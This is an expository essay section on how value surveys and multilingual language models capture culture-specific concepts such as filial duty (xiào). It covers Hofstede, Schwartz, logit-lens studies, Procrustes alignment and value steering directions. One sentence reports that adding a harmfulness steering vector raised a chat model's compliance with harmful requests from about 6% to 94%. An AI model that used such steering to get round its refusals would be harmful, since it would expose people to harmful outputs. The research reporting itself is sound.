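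A word might also change how people see the things it covers. To test this, Rissman and colleagues asked 124 people to rate the similarity of pairs such as a mountain and a valley. Chinese has a word, *dìxíng*, for a category that includes mountains, valleys and rivers, but Chinese speakers did not rate these as more alike than English speakers did. There was also no measurable difference across the 20 categories as a whole. The lexical gaps made communication worse, but the study found no sign of a conceptual gap, though it could have missed a small effect.

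Five percentage points is a modest loss, and Rissman and colleagues think that an experienced translator, or people who can ask each other questions, might avoid it. But many ways of eliciting values don't allow questions. An annotator who types a reason into a comment box is in much the same position as a Director. English-speaking Directors wrote an average of 2.2 words per clue, and nobody could ask them what they meant. We might expect less to be lost in an interview with follow-up questions than on a form.

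The experiment used everyday categories such as snacks and vehicles, and only one of the 20, "crimes", was closely related to morality. The loss could be larger for values, because misunderstandings about them can be harder to notice. A wrong guess about *tiáowèipǐn* shows up as soon as someone picks the wrong word, but two people can agree about "respect for parents" for years without noticing that only one of them means sending money. The loss could also be smaller, because people have much more practice explaining their duties to their parents than describing seasonings.

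### How value surveys get their categories

Directors knew which category they wanted to convey, but in most value surveys the researcher chooses the categories in advance, and respondents can only say how much each one matters to them. Psychologists and sociologists worried about this for decades before language models existed, and developers now build AI datasets from some of the same surveys.

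The American psychologist Milton Rokeach published an influential survey in 1973, in which people ranked 36 values, such as honesty, salvation and a world at peace. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, explains that Rokeach gathered values from the academic literature, from interviews with people in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then reduced them to a set that overlapped as little as possible. Rokeach wanted the list to apply everywhere but wrote that nobody could yet claim it did.

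The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede started from data that already existed. IBM had collected more than 100,000 questionnaires about work from its employees in 40 countries. Hofstede averaged the answers for each country and looked for groups of questions whose averages rose and fell together. This produced four dimensions:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal
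- uncertainty avoidance, or how uneasy people are about the unpredictable
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity, Hofstede's labels for putting competition and success above modesty and care, or the reverse.

Two later projects were broader. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) describe GLOBE, which surveyed middle managers in 62 societies in the mid-1990s and largely extended Hofstede's framework, and the World Values Survey, which by then had surveyed the general population of 97 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarise the World Values Survey on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation in public life. Religion, deference to authority and strong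 ties between parents and children all count towards the traditional end of the first dimension. The accountant in Taipei might give up a career for her parents, never visit a temple and argue with her boss, and her score on that dimension would fall somewhere in the middle.

Schwartz's survey lists 56 values, grouped into ten broader types such as security, achievement and benevolence. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to −1 (opposed to my values). Schwartz preferred ratings to Rokeach's rankings partly because researchers can add new values to a rated list without changing the scores of the old ones.

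All of these methods can only find dimensions that their questions touch on. Suppose that the average answer of country $c$ to question $j$ depends on several underlying dimensions:

$$x_{cj} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{ck} + e_{cj}$$

Here $f_{ck}$ is the country's position on dimension $k$, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly question $j$ reflects that dimension, and $e_{cj}$ is everything else. If $\lambda_{jk}$ is zero for every question in the survey, dimension $k$ drops out of the data, however much countries differ on it. The same happens in a preference dataset when neither candidate answer touches on filial duty.

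### A survey that started from Chinese values

Hofstede's four dimensions seemed to pass an early test. The psychologist Michael Bond had been studying answers to Rokeach's survey from students in Asian and Pacific countries. In *Hofstede's Culture Dimensions* (1984), Hofstede and Bond reanalysed those answers and found that the dimensions matched those from the IBM data well, although only six countries appeared in both. But as Hofstede (2019) recalls in *The Nationality of Theories*, he and Bond wondered whether the results were similar because the researchers were similar. Westerners had written both sets of questions, so both could easily have left out the same things.

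Bond, who worked in Hong Kong, therefore developed a new survey with Chinese colleagues, starting from values that mattered in Chinese culture. The 40 items included filial piety, thrift, persistence, having a sense of shame and protecting one's face. University students in 22 countries rated them (Hofstede's later account gives 23), and the team published the results in 1987 under the name "the Chinese Culture Connection".

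An analysis of the country averages again produced four dimensions, which the team called integration, human-heartedness, moral discipline and Confucian work dynamism. The first three correlated strongly with three of Hofstede's dimensions. Confucian work dynamism, which set persistence and thrift against values such as personal steadiness and respect for tradition, matched none of his, but it correlated at 0.70 with countries' economic growth between 1965 and 1984. Hofstede later added it to his model as a fifth dimension, called "long-term versus short-term orientation".

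The Chinese survey, in turn, found nothing like uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede says each survey missed a dimension because it lacked the relevant questions. Yet each missing dimension was as important for telling countries apart as the ones the survey did find.

This is the best historical example of a survey missing a value because of who wrote it, but the statistics are fairly weak. With 40 items and only 22 country averages, some dimensions could appear by chance, and a few fast-growing East Asian economies may account for much of the correlation with growth. Chance is now a less likely explanation because, according to Hofstede, Michael Minkov found a reliable substitute for the dimension in World Values Survey data from 1995 to 2004, extending it to more than 90 countries. That survey began as a European project, so its authors had evidently asked some relevant questions without having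 this dimension in mind.

The survey describes individuals less well. Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) gave it to 1,548 people in German, English and Taiwanese samples. Their best version kept 29 items and two dimensions, and still didn't fit the answers very well. This does not contradict the 1987 result, because countries and individuals can show different patterns. A country with many thrifty people may also have many persistent ones, even if its thrifty people are no more persistent than their neighbours.

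Filial piety was one of the 40 items, but the analysis placed it at one end of the integration dimension, opposite tolerance and harmony with others. A researcher who used only the four dimension scores would see no separate figure for it. The list also did not cover everything valued in the culture it came from. *A classification of Chinese culture* (Fan, 2000) expanded the 40 values to 71.

Psychologists developing the South African Personality Inventory started from ordinary speech instead of experts' lists. The inventory measures personality, not values, but missing items are a problem for both kinds of survey. In a study published in 2012, Nel, Valchev and colleagues interviewed 1,216 speakers of South Africa's 11 official languages and sorted their descriptions of people into nine clusters. Some clusters, such as conscientiousness and extraversion, were familiar from Western personality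 tests. Others, including relationship harmony and "facilitating" (guiding and encouraging others), described how a person treats other people in more detail than those tests usually do. The interviews are good evidence that people talk about such qualities, but they don't show that each one is a separate trait.

### Schwartz's case for a shared structure

Schwartz has the strongest reply to the worry that surveys miss local values. His theory of ten value types starts from three requirements that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. If values are responses to these requirements, cultures may name and rank them differently, but the basic types should be the same everywhere.

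To test this, Schwartz collected answers from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. For each sample, a computer program turned the correlations between the 56 values into a map. If people who cared about an exciting life also tended to care about a varied one, those two values appeared close together. Schwartz checked whether each map divided into ten regions, one for each type. In 84% of samples, every type had its own region or shared one with a type the theory placed next to it.

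Local researchers could add values they thought were missing, and did so in 19 samples. If the theory had overlooked a whole type of value, the additions might have formed a new region. This happened only once, when four values about good citizenship formed a separate region among Polish teachers. Among Polish students, the same four values fell within security. Every other added value fell in a suitable existing region; chastity, for example, fell in tradition. Maps of the full survey also had no large holes, whereas a visible hole appeared when Schwartz removed a whole group of related types from the analysis.

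This is good evidence that the survey covers every broad area of human motivation, at least in literate societies, but much weaker evidence that it includes every particular value. It takes several values to form a region, so a single value added by local researchers can only land in or between existing regions. If someone had added *xiào*, it would probably have landed near tradition or conformity, and Schwartz would have counted that as a success for the theory. But its position on the map wouldn't show what *xiào* requires of people in Taiwan, which a developer needs to know if they want a model to advise them.

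Requiring value types to be universal also excludes some values. Schwartz considered an eleventh type, spirituality, but dropped it because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. That made sense for a theory of universal values, but anyone trying to record the variety of human values would want to keep it.

The theory also fitted somewhat less well in the Far East and South America than in Western countries. Only one of the 97 samples, a group of 202 teachers in Taiwan, had an order of types that wasn't clearly closer to the theory than a random order would be. We shouldn't read much into a single sample, and several Japanese samples matched almost perfectly. Still, a developer interested in Taiwan couldn't safely assume that the ten types describe people there as well as they describe people in Spain.

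Schwartz's survey contains an item close to filial duty, "honouring parents and elders", which is grouped under conformity with politeness, obedience and self-discipline. Suppose the accountant rates honouring her parents at 7, self-discipline at 4, politeness at 3 and obedience at 2. Her average for conformity is 4, the same as for someone who rates all four at 4. She gave a clear answer to a relevant question, but the average doesn't show how highly she rated honouring her parents.

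Researchers who keep the original answers can later divide a type more finely. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) did this in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* when they expanded the ten values to 19. One of the new values was face, which they define as maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation. The older survey had two items about face, both under power. On maps from many countries, these items lay closer to security than the other power items did, so they made face a separate value. They separated humility from tradition in a similar way.

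Supporters of the theory can fairly cite this as a case of researchers correcting their own list. But the correction depended on the older survey including items about face. Schwartz's other main questionnaire, in which people say how similar they are to short portraits of imaginary people, had none. With data from that questionnaire alone, the maps could not have shown that anything was missing.

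Schwartz and colleagues then tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries, including Finland, Italy, Turkey and the United States, and the answers supported treating all 19 as distinct. None of the countries was in Africa or in East Asia, where researchers have paid most attention to face. Filial duty is still not one of the 19. Schwartz and colleagues assign the older item about honouring parents to "conformity–interpersonal", which they define as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. That motive could explain why somebody phones home every Sunday, but it poorly describes why the accountant turned down Vancouver.

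Even if the list misses some values, many of the most important ones may be common to everyone. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report considerable agreement between cultures about how values rank in importance. If so, a survey that misses a local value could still give a roughly correct picture of what people care about. It would be least reliable on the questions where communities disagree, which matter most for pluralistic alignment.

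### When a good translation measures something else

Even when a survey includes the right question and translates it carefully, it can measure different things in different places, as happened with "immoral" and *bu daode*. Psychologists say a survey has measurement equivalence (or invariance) when it measures the same thing in the same way in every group.

The usual tests start from a simple model of how a person in group $g$ answers a question:

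$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g v + e$$

Here $v$ is how strongly the person holds the value, and $\lambda_g$ is how much the answer changes with $v$. The starting point $\tau_g$ raises or lowers everyone's answers in the group, whatever their values, and $e$ is random error. Researchers first check that the same questions belong together in each group. Then they check whether $\lambda$ is the same across groups. If it is, they can compare how a value relates to other things, such as voting. To compare averages between groups, they also need $\tau$ to be the same.

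Suppose a perfectly translated survey measures how much people care about their families by asking whether they send money to their parents. In one country the state pays generous pensions, and in another it pays almost none. People in both care equally, with $v = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, but the lack of pensions adds one point to everyone's answer in the second country. The averages are then 4 and 5, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that people in the second country care more. If the second country also legally required everyone to send money, the answers would hardly depend on how much people care, and $\lambda$ would be close to zero.

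Real surveys have this problem even with simple words. For Schwartz's survey, researchers in each country prepared a version in the local language and had it translated back as a check. Schwartz obtained a second, independent back-translation for nearly every language. "Healthy" should be about as easy to translate as any word on the list, and the theory treats it as part of security. Yet Schwartz and colleagues later found "healthy" in regions distant from security in 45% of 255 samples. They concluded that its meaning may vary considerably between cultures. Back-translation can't reveal this because it only shows whether the words match.

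Questionnaires need to be checked for equivalence even between neighbouring countries. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) tested two versions of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire in Germany and Poland. The European Social Survey uses the shorter version, and several studies have found that average scores from it may not be comparable between countries. This was one reason for the 19 narrower values, since questions about a single narrow goal are more likely to work the same way across countries.

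Equivalence tests protect researchers from false comparisons, but they don't reveal missing values. They apply only to the questions in the survey, so a questionnaire with no item about filial duty could pass every test. They can even make an omission more likely. For fair comparisons between nations, Schwartz sensibly advises using only values with similar meanings across cultures. Suppose a survey includes an item about *xiào*, and Taiwanese answers to it correlate with answers about caring for family, while Italian answers correlate with answers about obedience. The item would fail the test, and a researcher following the advice would leave it out of the comparison.

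## Do multilingual models share one set of concepts, and does English shape it?

We can check whether a survey has missed a value by reading its questions, but a language model has no list of concepts to read. Whatever concepts it has are patterns in the numbers it computes while processing text, so researchers have to infer them.

Most of the evidence favours a concept space that is largely shared across languages. With a shared space, a model could use what it learned about *xiào* from Chinese text when someone writes in English. But English usually has the most training text, so it might determine which distinctions the space contains. A model with separate concepts for each language could learn *xiào* without interference from English, but someone writing in English would benefit little from what it had learned. English shapes the shared space more in some models than in others, and its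 apparent influence also depends on how researchers measure it.

### Reading intermediate states as words

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the result by a table called the unembedding matrix, $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

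The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. The numbers have the same format at every layer, so we can take the state $h^{(j)}$ after layer $j$ and treat it as if it were the final one:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}(U h^{(j)})$$

Suppose a state consists of three numbers, (2, 1, 5). The row for English "flower" is (1, 0, 0), and the row for Chinese *huā* ("flower") is (0, 1, 0). Their scores are 2 and 1, and if these were the only two words, softmax would give "flower" a probability of 73%. The 5 has no effect because both rows have a zero in that position, although later layers could still use it. The lens shows which words a state is close to, but misses anything in the state that doesn't bear on the next word.

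Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training data was mostly English and only 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* for the model to translate into Chinese. The lens found nothing recognisable in the first 40 of the largest version's 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70 it favoured the English word, "flower". It favoured the Chinese word only in the last ten layers.

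Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers handle abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the training data contained so much English. They thought it was too simple to say that the model translates everything into English, works on it there and translates the result back, because most of the model's internal state during the English phase had little to do with predicting any word.

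Their test could not include concepts that English has no word for. To read the probabilities directly, they used 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. *Xiào* probably would not have qualified, since its usual translation, "filial piety", is two words.

### How English are the middle layers?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write hundreds of whole sentences, rather than single words, and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the intermediate layers. When the models wrote Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words, which matters here because words for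 values are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Schut and colleagues also used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's intermediate states to change what it writes. For example, subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love" gives a vector that pushes the output towards love. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, even when that language was French or Mandarin. This is stronger evidence than the lens provides, because it shows an effect on the output. They concluded that these models make important choices about meaning in a space centred on English.

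English doesn't dominate every model in this way. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 with BLOOM, whose training data was only 31% English. The researchers asked factual questions in Chinese and identified the language of the ten most likely tokens at each layer. In the middle and upper layers, these tokens were mostly English in Llama 2 but a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM. The balance of languages in the training data probably explains much of this difference, although the BLOOM model was also far smaller. Even in BLOOM, Chinese questions mostly produced words in European languages.

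Some errors arose late in the model's processing. When Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. If the same thing happens with values, a poor answer in Chinese doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

The role of English also varies with model size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At intermediate layers, they compared the probability of each answer in the language of the question with that of its English translation. The smallest models favoured English in the middle layers, whereas the largest tended to favour the language of the question. Models generally did worse in languages where they moved further from English, and their answers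 in those languages agreed less with their answers in others, though the effect was weaker in larger models. Steering the smaller models towards English improved their scores.

Lim and colleagues therefore recommend putting more knowledge into the shared space. That makes sense for facts like the capital of Canada, which is the same in every language, but it's less clearly desirable for values. A model could give more consistent advice about leaving one's parents simply by treating *xiào* as "respect" in both languages.

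Newer models also differ from one another. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen 3 and to two models with additional Japanese training, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Qwen 3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two. CAT-Thinking produced mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onward, while many of the tokens in Qwen 3 and Swallow were Chinese. So languages other than English can also dominate the intermediate states.

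All these lens results depend on the lens being a fair instrument, which Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, give reasons to doubt. They examined the same intermediate states with three methods:

- the ordinary logit lens
- a tuned lens, which first adjusts each state to look more like a final one
- a statistical model that ignores words, learns where the states for text in each language usually lie, and reports which language's region a new state falls in.

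The ordinary lens showed much more English than the other two methods. In Llama 3.1, for instance, it still showed a lot of English at layers where the third method already favoured the language of the question.

Each method has a built-in bias. The ordinary lens applies a table meant for the last layer to states that may be arranged differently. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it can hide a real intermediate step in English. The third method is trained on states labelled with the input language, so it will tend to find that language. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which is right, because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly.

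Still, both the ordinary lens and the third method showed little English in Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, so the differences between models aren't just a product of the lens. I would trust comparisons of how English-centred two models are more than estimates of how much of a model's processing is in English.

Bayazit and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, caused little systematic change in how English the model's internal states were. They had expected it to make the states more English, since its examples are often less multilingual than the pretraining text. So if a tuned assistant stops mentioning filial duty, the reason is probably not a general shift towards English inside the model. The study tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so larger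 ones might differ.

### Moving a concept between languages

We can test more directly whether languages share a concept by taking it from some languages and inserting it into others. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Meanings Meet* with EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, they recorded the model's states while it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, and averaged them. They then asked it to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but replaced its states with the averaged ones for "mill". The model wrote *moulin*, the French word for mill. If the model had stored an unrelated concept of a mill for each language, the average would have been meaningless.

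They tested 256 pairs of concepts this way. For most pairs of languages, the model produced the inserted concept about as accurately as when they simply asked it to translate the word, or more accurately. For translation from French to English, the inserted states came from 42 pairings of seven other languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Polish, so the states did not have to involve English.

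The shared space appeared early in training, and languages with more training text were better connected to it. EuroLLM largely failed to translate words to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were absent from its training data.

Körner and colleagues also checked French-to-English translations by hand, which few earlier studies had done. Inserting the averaged states sometimes seemed to improve translation, but some of these apparent gains came only from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. Without inserted states, the model translated *pécheur* ("sinner") as "fisherman" (*pêcheur*), which differs only by an accent in French. This mistake replaced a moral concept with an occupation, but a single error of this kind barely affects average accuracy.

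Other evidence suggests that a state is roughly the sum of a concept and a language. Schut and colleagues blended a model's states for the same fact in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, without much loss of accuracy. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in NLLB-200, a translation model, across 135 languages. The model's embeddings of isolated words grouped mainly by language, and a measure of how distinct the concepts were was 1.15, barely above the chance level of 1.01. After subtracting each language's average embedding, it rose to 2.46. But this subtraction removes only what all the words in a language have in common, so if *xiào* means something different from its English translation, that difference remains.

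### Rotating one space onto another

Researchers can also compare whole vocabularies, but they first have to align the embeddings by using Procrustes analysis to rotate one space onto the other. The coordinates are arbitrary, so two models trained on the same text from different random starting points would put the same words in different places.

It starts with a seed dictionary, a list of word pairs that mean the same thing. The embeddings from one language form the rows of a matrix $X$, and their translations form the matching rows of $Y$. The method then finds the $W$ that brings the two closest together:

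$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F$$

The double bars measure the total remaining distance between the pairs. The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles within a language, so the method can't stretch the space to make the pairs match. The exact solution is $W^* = PQ^\top$, where $P\Sigma Q^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

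In an invented two-dimensional example, the seed dictionary contains only "mother" and "tree", and the best $W$ is a 90° anticlockwise rotation.

| Concept | English position | After rotation | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| tree | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| filial piety / *xiào* | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The rotation matches both dictionary words perfectly, but "filial piety" ends up one unit away from *xiào*. In this example, *xiào* is closer to "mother" than "filial piety" is.

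*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces such maps between languages to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. It points out that Procrustes analysis needs the same number of dimensions in both spaces, assumes a linear relationship, and requires matching pairs, which researchers either supply or infer from the data. Choosing the pairs is a problem for values, because pairing *xiào* with "respect" already assumes that they match.

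Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, used the method on 4,397 concepts in seven languages. They learned a rotation into English from 3,000 concepts, then checked how often each remaining concept was closest to its correct English equivalent. These are the results for abstract concepts, such as happiness, in two models with 13 billion parameters:

| Model | French | Romanian | Basque | Finnish | Japanese | Thai |
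|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 63% | 46% | 17% | 21% | 26% | 2% |
| Aya 101 | 58% | 52% | 28% | 41% | 36% | 33% |

Llama 2 did better than Aya in French but failed almost completely in Thai. Whether a model "aligns concepts across languages" can therefore depend on which language its user speaks.

Abstract concepts aligned better than physical ones, the opposite of what Lewis and colleagues found in human writing. Peng and Søgaard attribute the advantage to frequency, since the typical abstract word in their test appeared about two and a half times as often in English Wikipedia as the typical physical one. Values are abstract too, but we shouldn't expect an uncommon phrase such as "filial piety" to benefit in the same way.

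More importantly, the test left out lexical gaps. Peng and Søgaard started from English nouns and kept only the concepts that all seven languages had words for in a set of linked dictionaries. Even if the test had included some difficult value words, the average score could have hidden the model's errors on them. If 20 of the 1,397 test concepts were values and the model got every one wrong, its score would fall by at most 1.4 percentage points.

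### Directions for values

Some researchers have looked for values inside models directly. They treat a value as a direction in the concept space, so that moving a state along it makes the output express more of that value. To find the direction, they collect $N$ pairs of texts, one in line with the value and one against it, and average the differences between the model's states for them:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

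Here $r_i^{+}$ is the state for the text that fits the value, and $r_i^{-}$ is the state for the text that conflicts with it. If the pairs are varied enough, differences in topic and style should roughly cancel out.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, applied this to seven concepts in 16 languages: commonsense morality, deontology (judging acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They tested whether each direction could pick out the positive text in new pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even the smallest models averaged over 65% in every language in their training data.

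Directions usually transferred from languages with a lot of training text to languages with little, and less often the other way. English directions could also change what a model did in other languages. Adding the English harmfulness direction to the states of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model raised the share of harmful requests it followed in other languages from about 6% to 94%.

This is convincing evidence that models share something about values across languages. But Xu and colleagues translated all their texts from English with Google Translate, and they deliberately left cultural differences for later work. Their Japanese direction for fairness, for example, came from Japanese translations of English sentences about stereotypes. It shows that a model can recognise an English test's idea of fairness in Japanese, but not that it has a concept such as *giri*.

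Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed directions for Schwartz's ten values in English and found that these also changed the models' answers to a values questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Each value had two directions, one computed from answers the model gave without special instructions and one from answers it gave after being told to prioritise the value. The two overlapped only partly, so a model may express a value well on request partly through processes it doesn't otherwise use. This is relevant to whether a model lacks a concept or just doesn't use it by default.

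In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. They had a model write dilemmas based on topics from the *People's Daily*, which trained student reviewers filtered. Directions computed from the Chinese dilemmas increased support for these values in five other languages, so value directions don't have to be computed from English to work across languages.

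They also found that one of the 12, national prosperity, has no direct counterpart in Schwartz's list, so a researcher who used only that list would have had no direction for it. Their own list matches the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, and it leaves out filial duty. The option that conflicts with each value always puts short-term or personal gain first, so the 12 directions may partly measure unselfishness in general.

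The models had shared directions, but their answers still differed between some languages. On Xu and colleagues' scale of agreement, Mistral 7B averaged 64 when asked in Chinese and 88 when asked in English.

### Does a second language change English concepts?

The models in these studies differ in size, design and training data, so it's hard to tell what any one language contributed. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) dealt with this by training 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters and the same design, vocabulary and training recipe. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They compared these with models that had learned only English, to see whether the second language changed English concepts.

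For example, brides often wear white in English-speaking countries and traditionally wear red in China, so a model trained on Chinese text as well as English might represent the English phrase "wedding dress" as closer to red.

For each pair of models, they used Procrustes analysis on 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's space onto the other's. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each one fell along 50 contrasts, such as white–red, duty–freedom and individualism–collectivism. If $x_w$ is the position of concept $w$ and $\hat{u}$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from one end of a contrast to the other, then $x_w \cdot \hat{u}$ shows how far along the contrast the concept lies. The disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is the average difference:

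$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left| x_w^a \cdot \hat{u}^a - x_w^b \cdot \hat{u}^b \right|$$

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random numbers ("seeds"). Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models and reported the remainder. They made four comparisons for each of the eight languages.

| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median extra disagreement |
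|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was above zero in all 32 cases, but fairly small. Two English-only models already disagreed by about 2.3 after short training and 3.2 after long training, so the second language added roughly 7% to 17%. The difference was also small by another measure. For a typical concept, two English-only models disagreed on 77% of its 25 nearest neighbours, compared with 79% for a bilingual and an English-only model.

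Some of this may not be due to the second language, because no comparison held both the amount of English and the total training constant. The bilingual model trained for twice as long when both models saw the same amount of English, and it saw half as much English when total training was equal. The language itself still seems to matter, since the same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model had learned. But the team trained each bilingual condition with only one seed, so chance could explain many of the individual movements.

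The effect was almost absent from the English word embeddings before any processing (0.014, compared with an average of 0.386 for states computed in context). It was largest in the middle layers, which fits other evidence that models handle shared meaning there. It was already present at the first check, after 500 training steps. It also remained when the team replaced the rotation with a more flexible alignment.

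The team tested 100 ordinary physical words, including names for parts of the body, and these moved slightly more than the main concepts (0.483 compared with 0.386). Learning another language therefore seems to rearrange English vocabulary in general rather than mainly culturally loaded concepts, and the experiment gives no sign that values are especially affected.

Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't test what the models write. A model might place "duty" a little closer to "freedom" and still give the same advice about a job in Vancouver. To find out, someone would need to train matched models large enough to give sensible advice, ask them all the same questions in English, and see whether the ones also trained on Chinese mentioned the parents more often.

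## What do models do with concepts that English has no word for?

For concepts that English has no word for, researchers have tested what models write and where they place the words. Models often do badly, but a low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a concept or just doesn't use it by default. *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* reports that models with similarly low accuracy on emotion tasks in Swahili can fail in quite different ways.

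### Finding words without a match

Jung, Cohen and Bergen aimed to build a detector for lexical gaps in their work on Korean and English emotion words. Li, Hauer and colleagues had tested an earlier method on family terms in *Translation-based Lexicalization Generation and Lexical Gap Detection*, but that method needs a hierarchy of concepts, and there is no agreed hierarchy for emotions or values. Jung and colleagues needed only word lists and a model's embeddings.

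Their lists contained 19 Korean adjectives with no one-word English translation and 27 English adjectives with none in Korean. They compared these gap words with 209 Korean and 235 English adjectives that did have a translation. For each word, they looked up the nearest neighbour in the other language.

Raw similarity can mislead here because some words are hubs, which lie fairly close to almost everything and so look like good matches for many words. To correct for this, the team used a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2017:

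$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The term $r(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and $r(y)$ is the same for $y$.

Suppose a Korean word has a cosine of 0.70 with "sad" and 0.65 with "wistful", and its own average, $r(x)$, is 0.60. "Sad" is a hub, with an average of 0.68, while the average for "wistful" is 0.50. The scores are then 0.12 for "sad" and 0.20 for "wistful", so "wistful" becomes the best match.

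The team calculated these scores in 4,000 embedding spaces for each language, one for each combination of ten model-layer pairs, four ways of transforming the embeddings and 100 random splits of the words. They then trained a classifier on the scores from the unrotated spaces. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random gap word as more gap-like than a random ordinary word.

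Flagging every word with an estimated probability of at least 0.5 caught 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. The missed English word was "lovesick". The missed Korean word has two senses, roughly "enraged" and "in one's glory", and English lacks a word for only one of them.

Those counts are probably too high. Jung and colleagues tried several strengths of a penalty that keeps the classifier simple, and chose one after seeing the results. With weaker penalties, the counts fell as low as 11 of 19 and 19 of 27, although the AUC hardly changed. They also describe the precision (the share of flagged words that are really gaps) at their threshold as moderate. Ordinary Korean words outnumbered gap words by 11 to 1, so if a classifier caught 18 gap words but also flagged three in ten ordinary words, only 22% of its list would be gaps. The method is useful for giving bilingual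 experts a shorter list to check, which is what the team recommends.

A weak match shows a gap between the two languages, but the model may still understand the Korean word. A weak match may even be a good sign. If a model treated *xiào* as a synonym of "respect", it would place the two close together and the detector would report no gap. The detector would be more likely to flag *xiào* if the model had learned what grown children owe their parents, because it would then place the word further from "respect". But a weak match could also be a bad sign, since a model might have a vague embedding for a word it has rarely seen. Distinguishing these cases requires testing what the model does with the word.

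Even for ordinary words, the nearest neighbour in the unrotated spaces was the correct translation only about 42% of the time. Procrustes alignment, learned from fewer than 200 word pairs, reduced this accuracy to 16–18% for words outside the training set. The nearest English word is therefore not a reliable definition of a Korean one.

### Family terms

*Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) distinguishes words for things that other cultures don't have from words whose obvious translation loses a detail, such as the several Chinese words for "uncle". Most kinship gaps are of the second kind. They are convenient to test because questions about family relationships have definite right answers.

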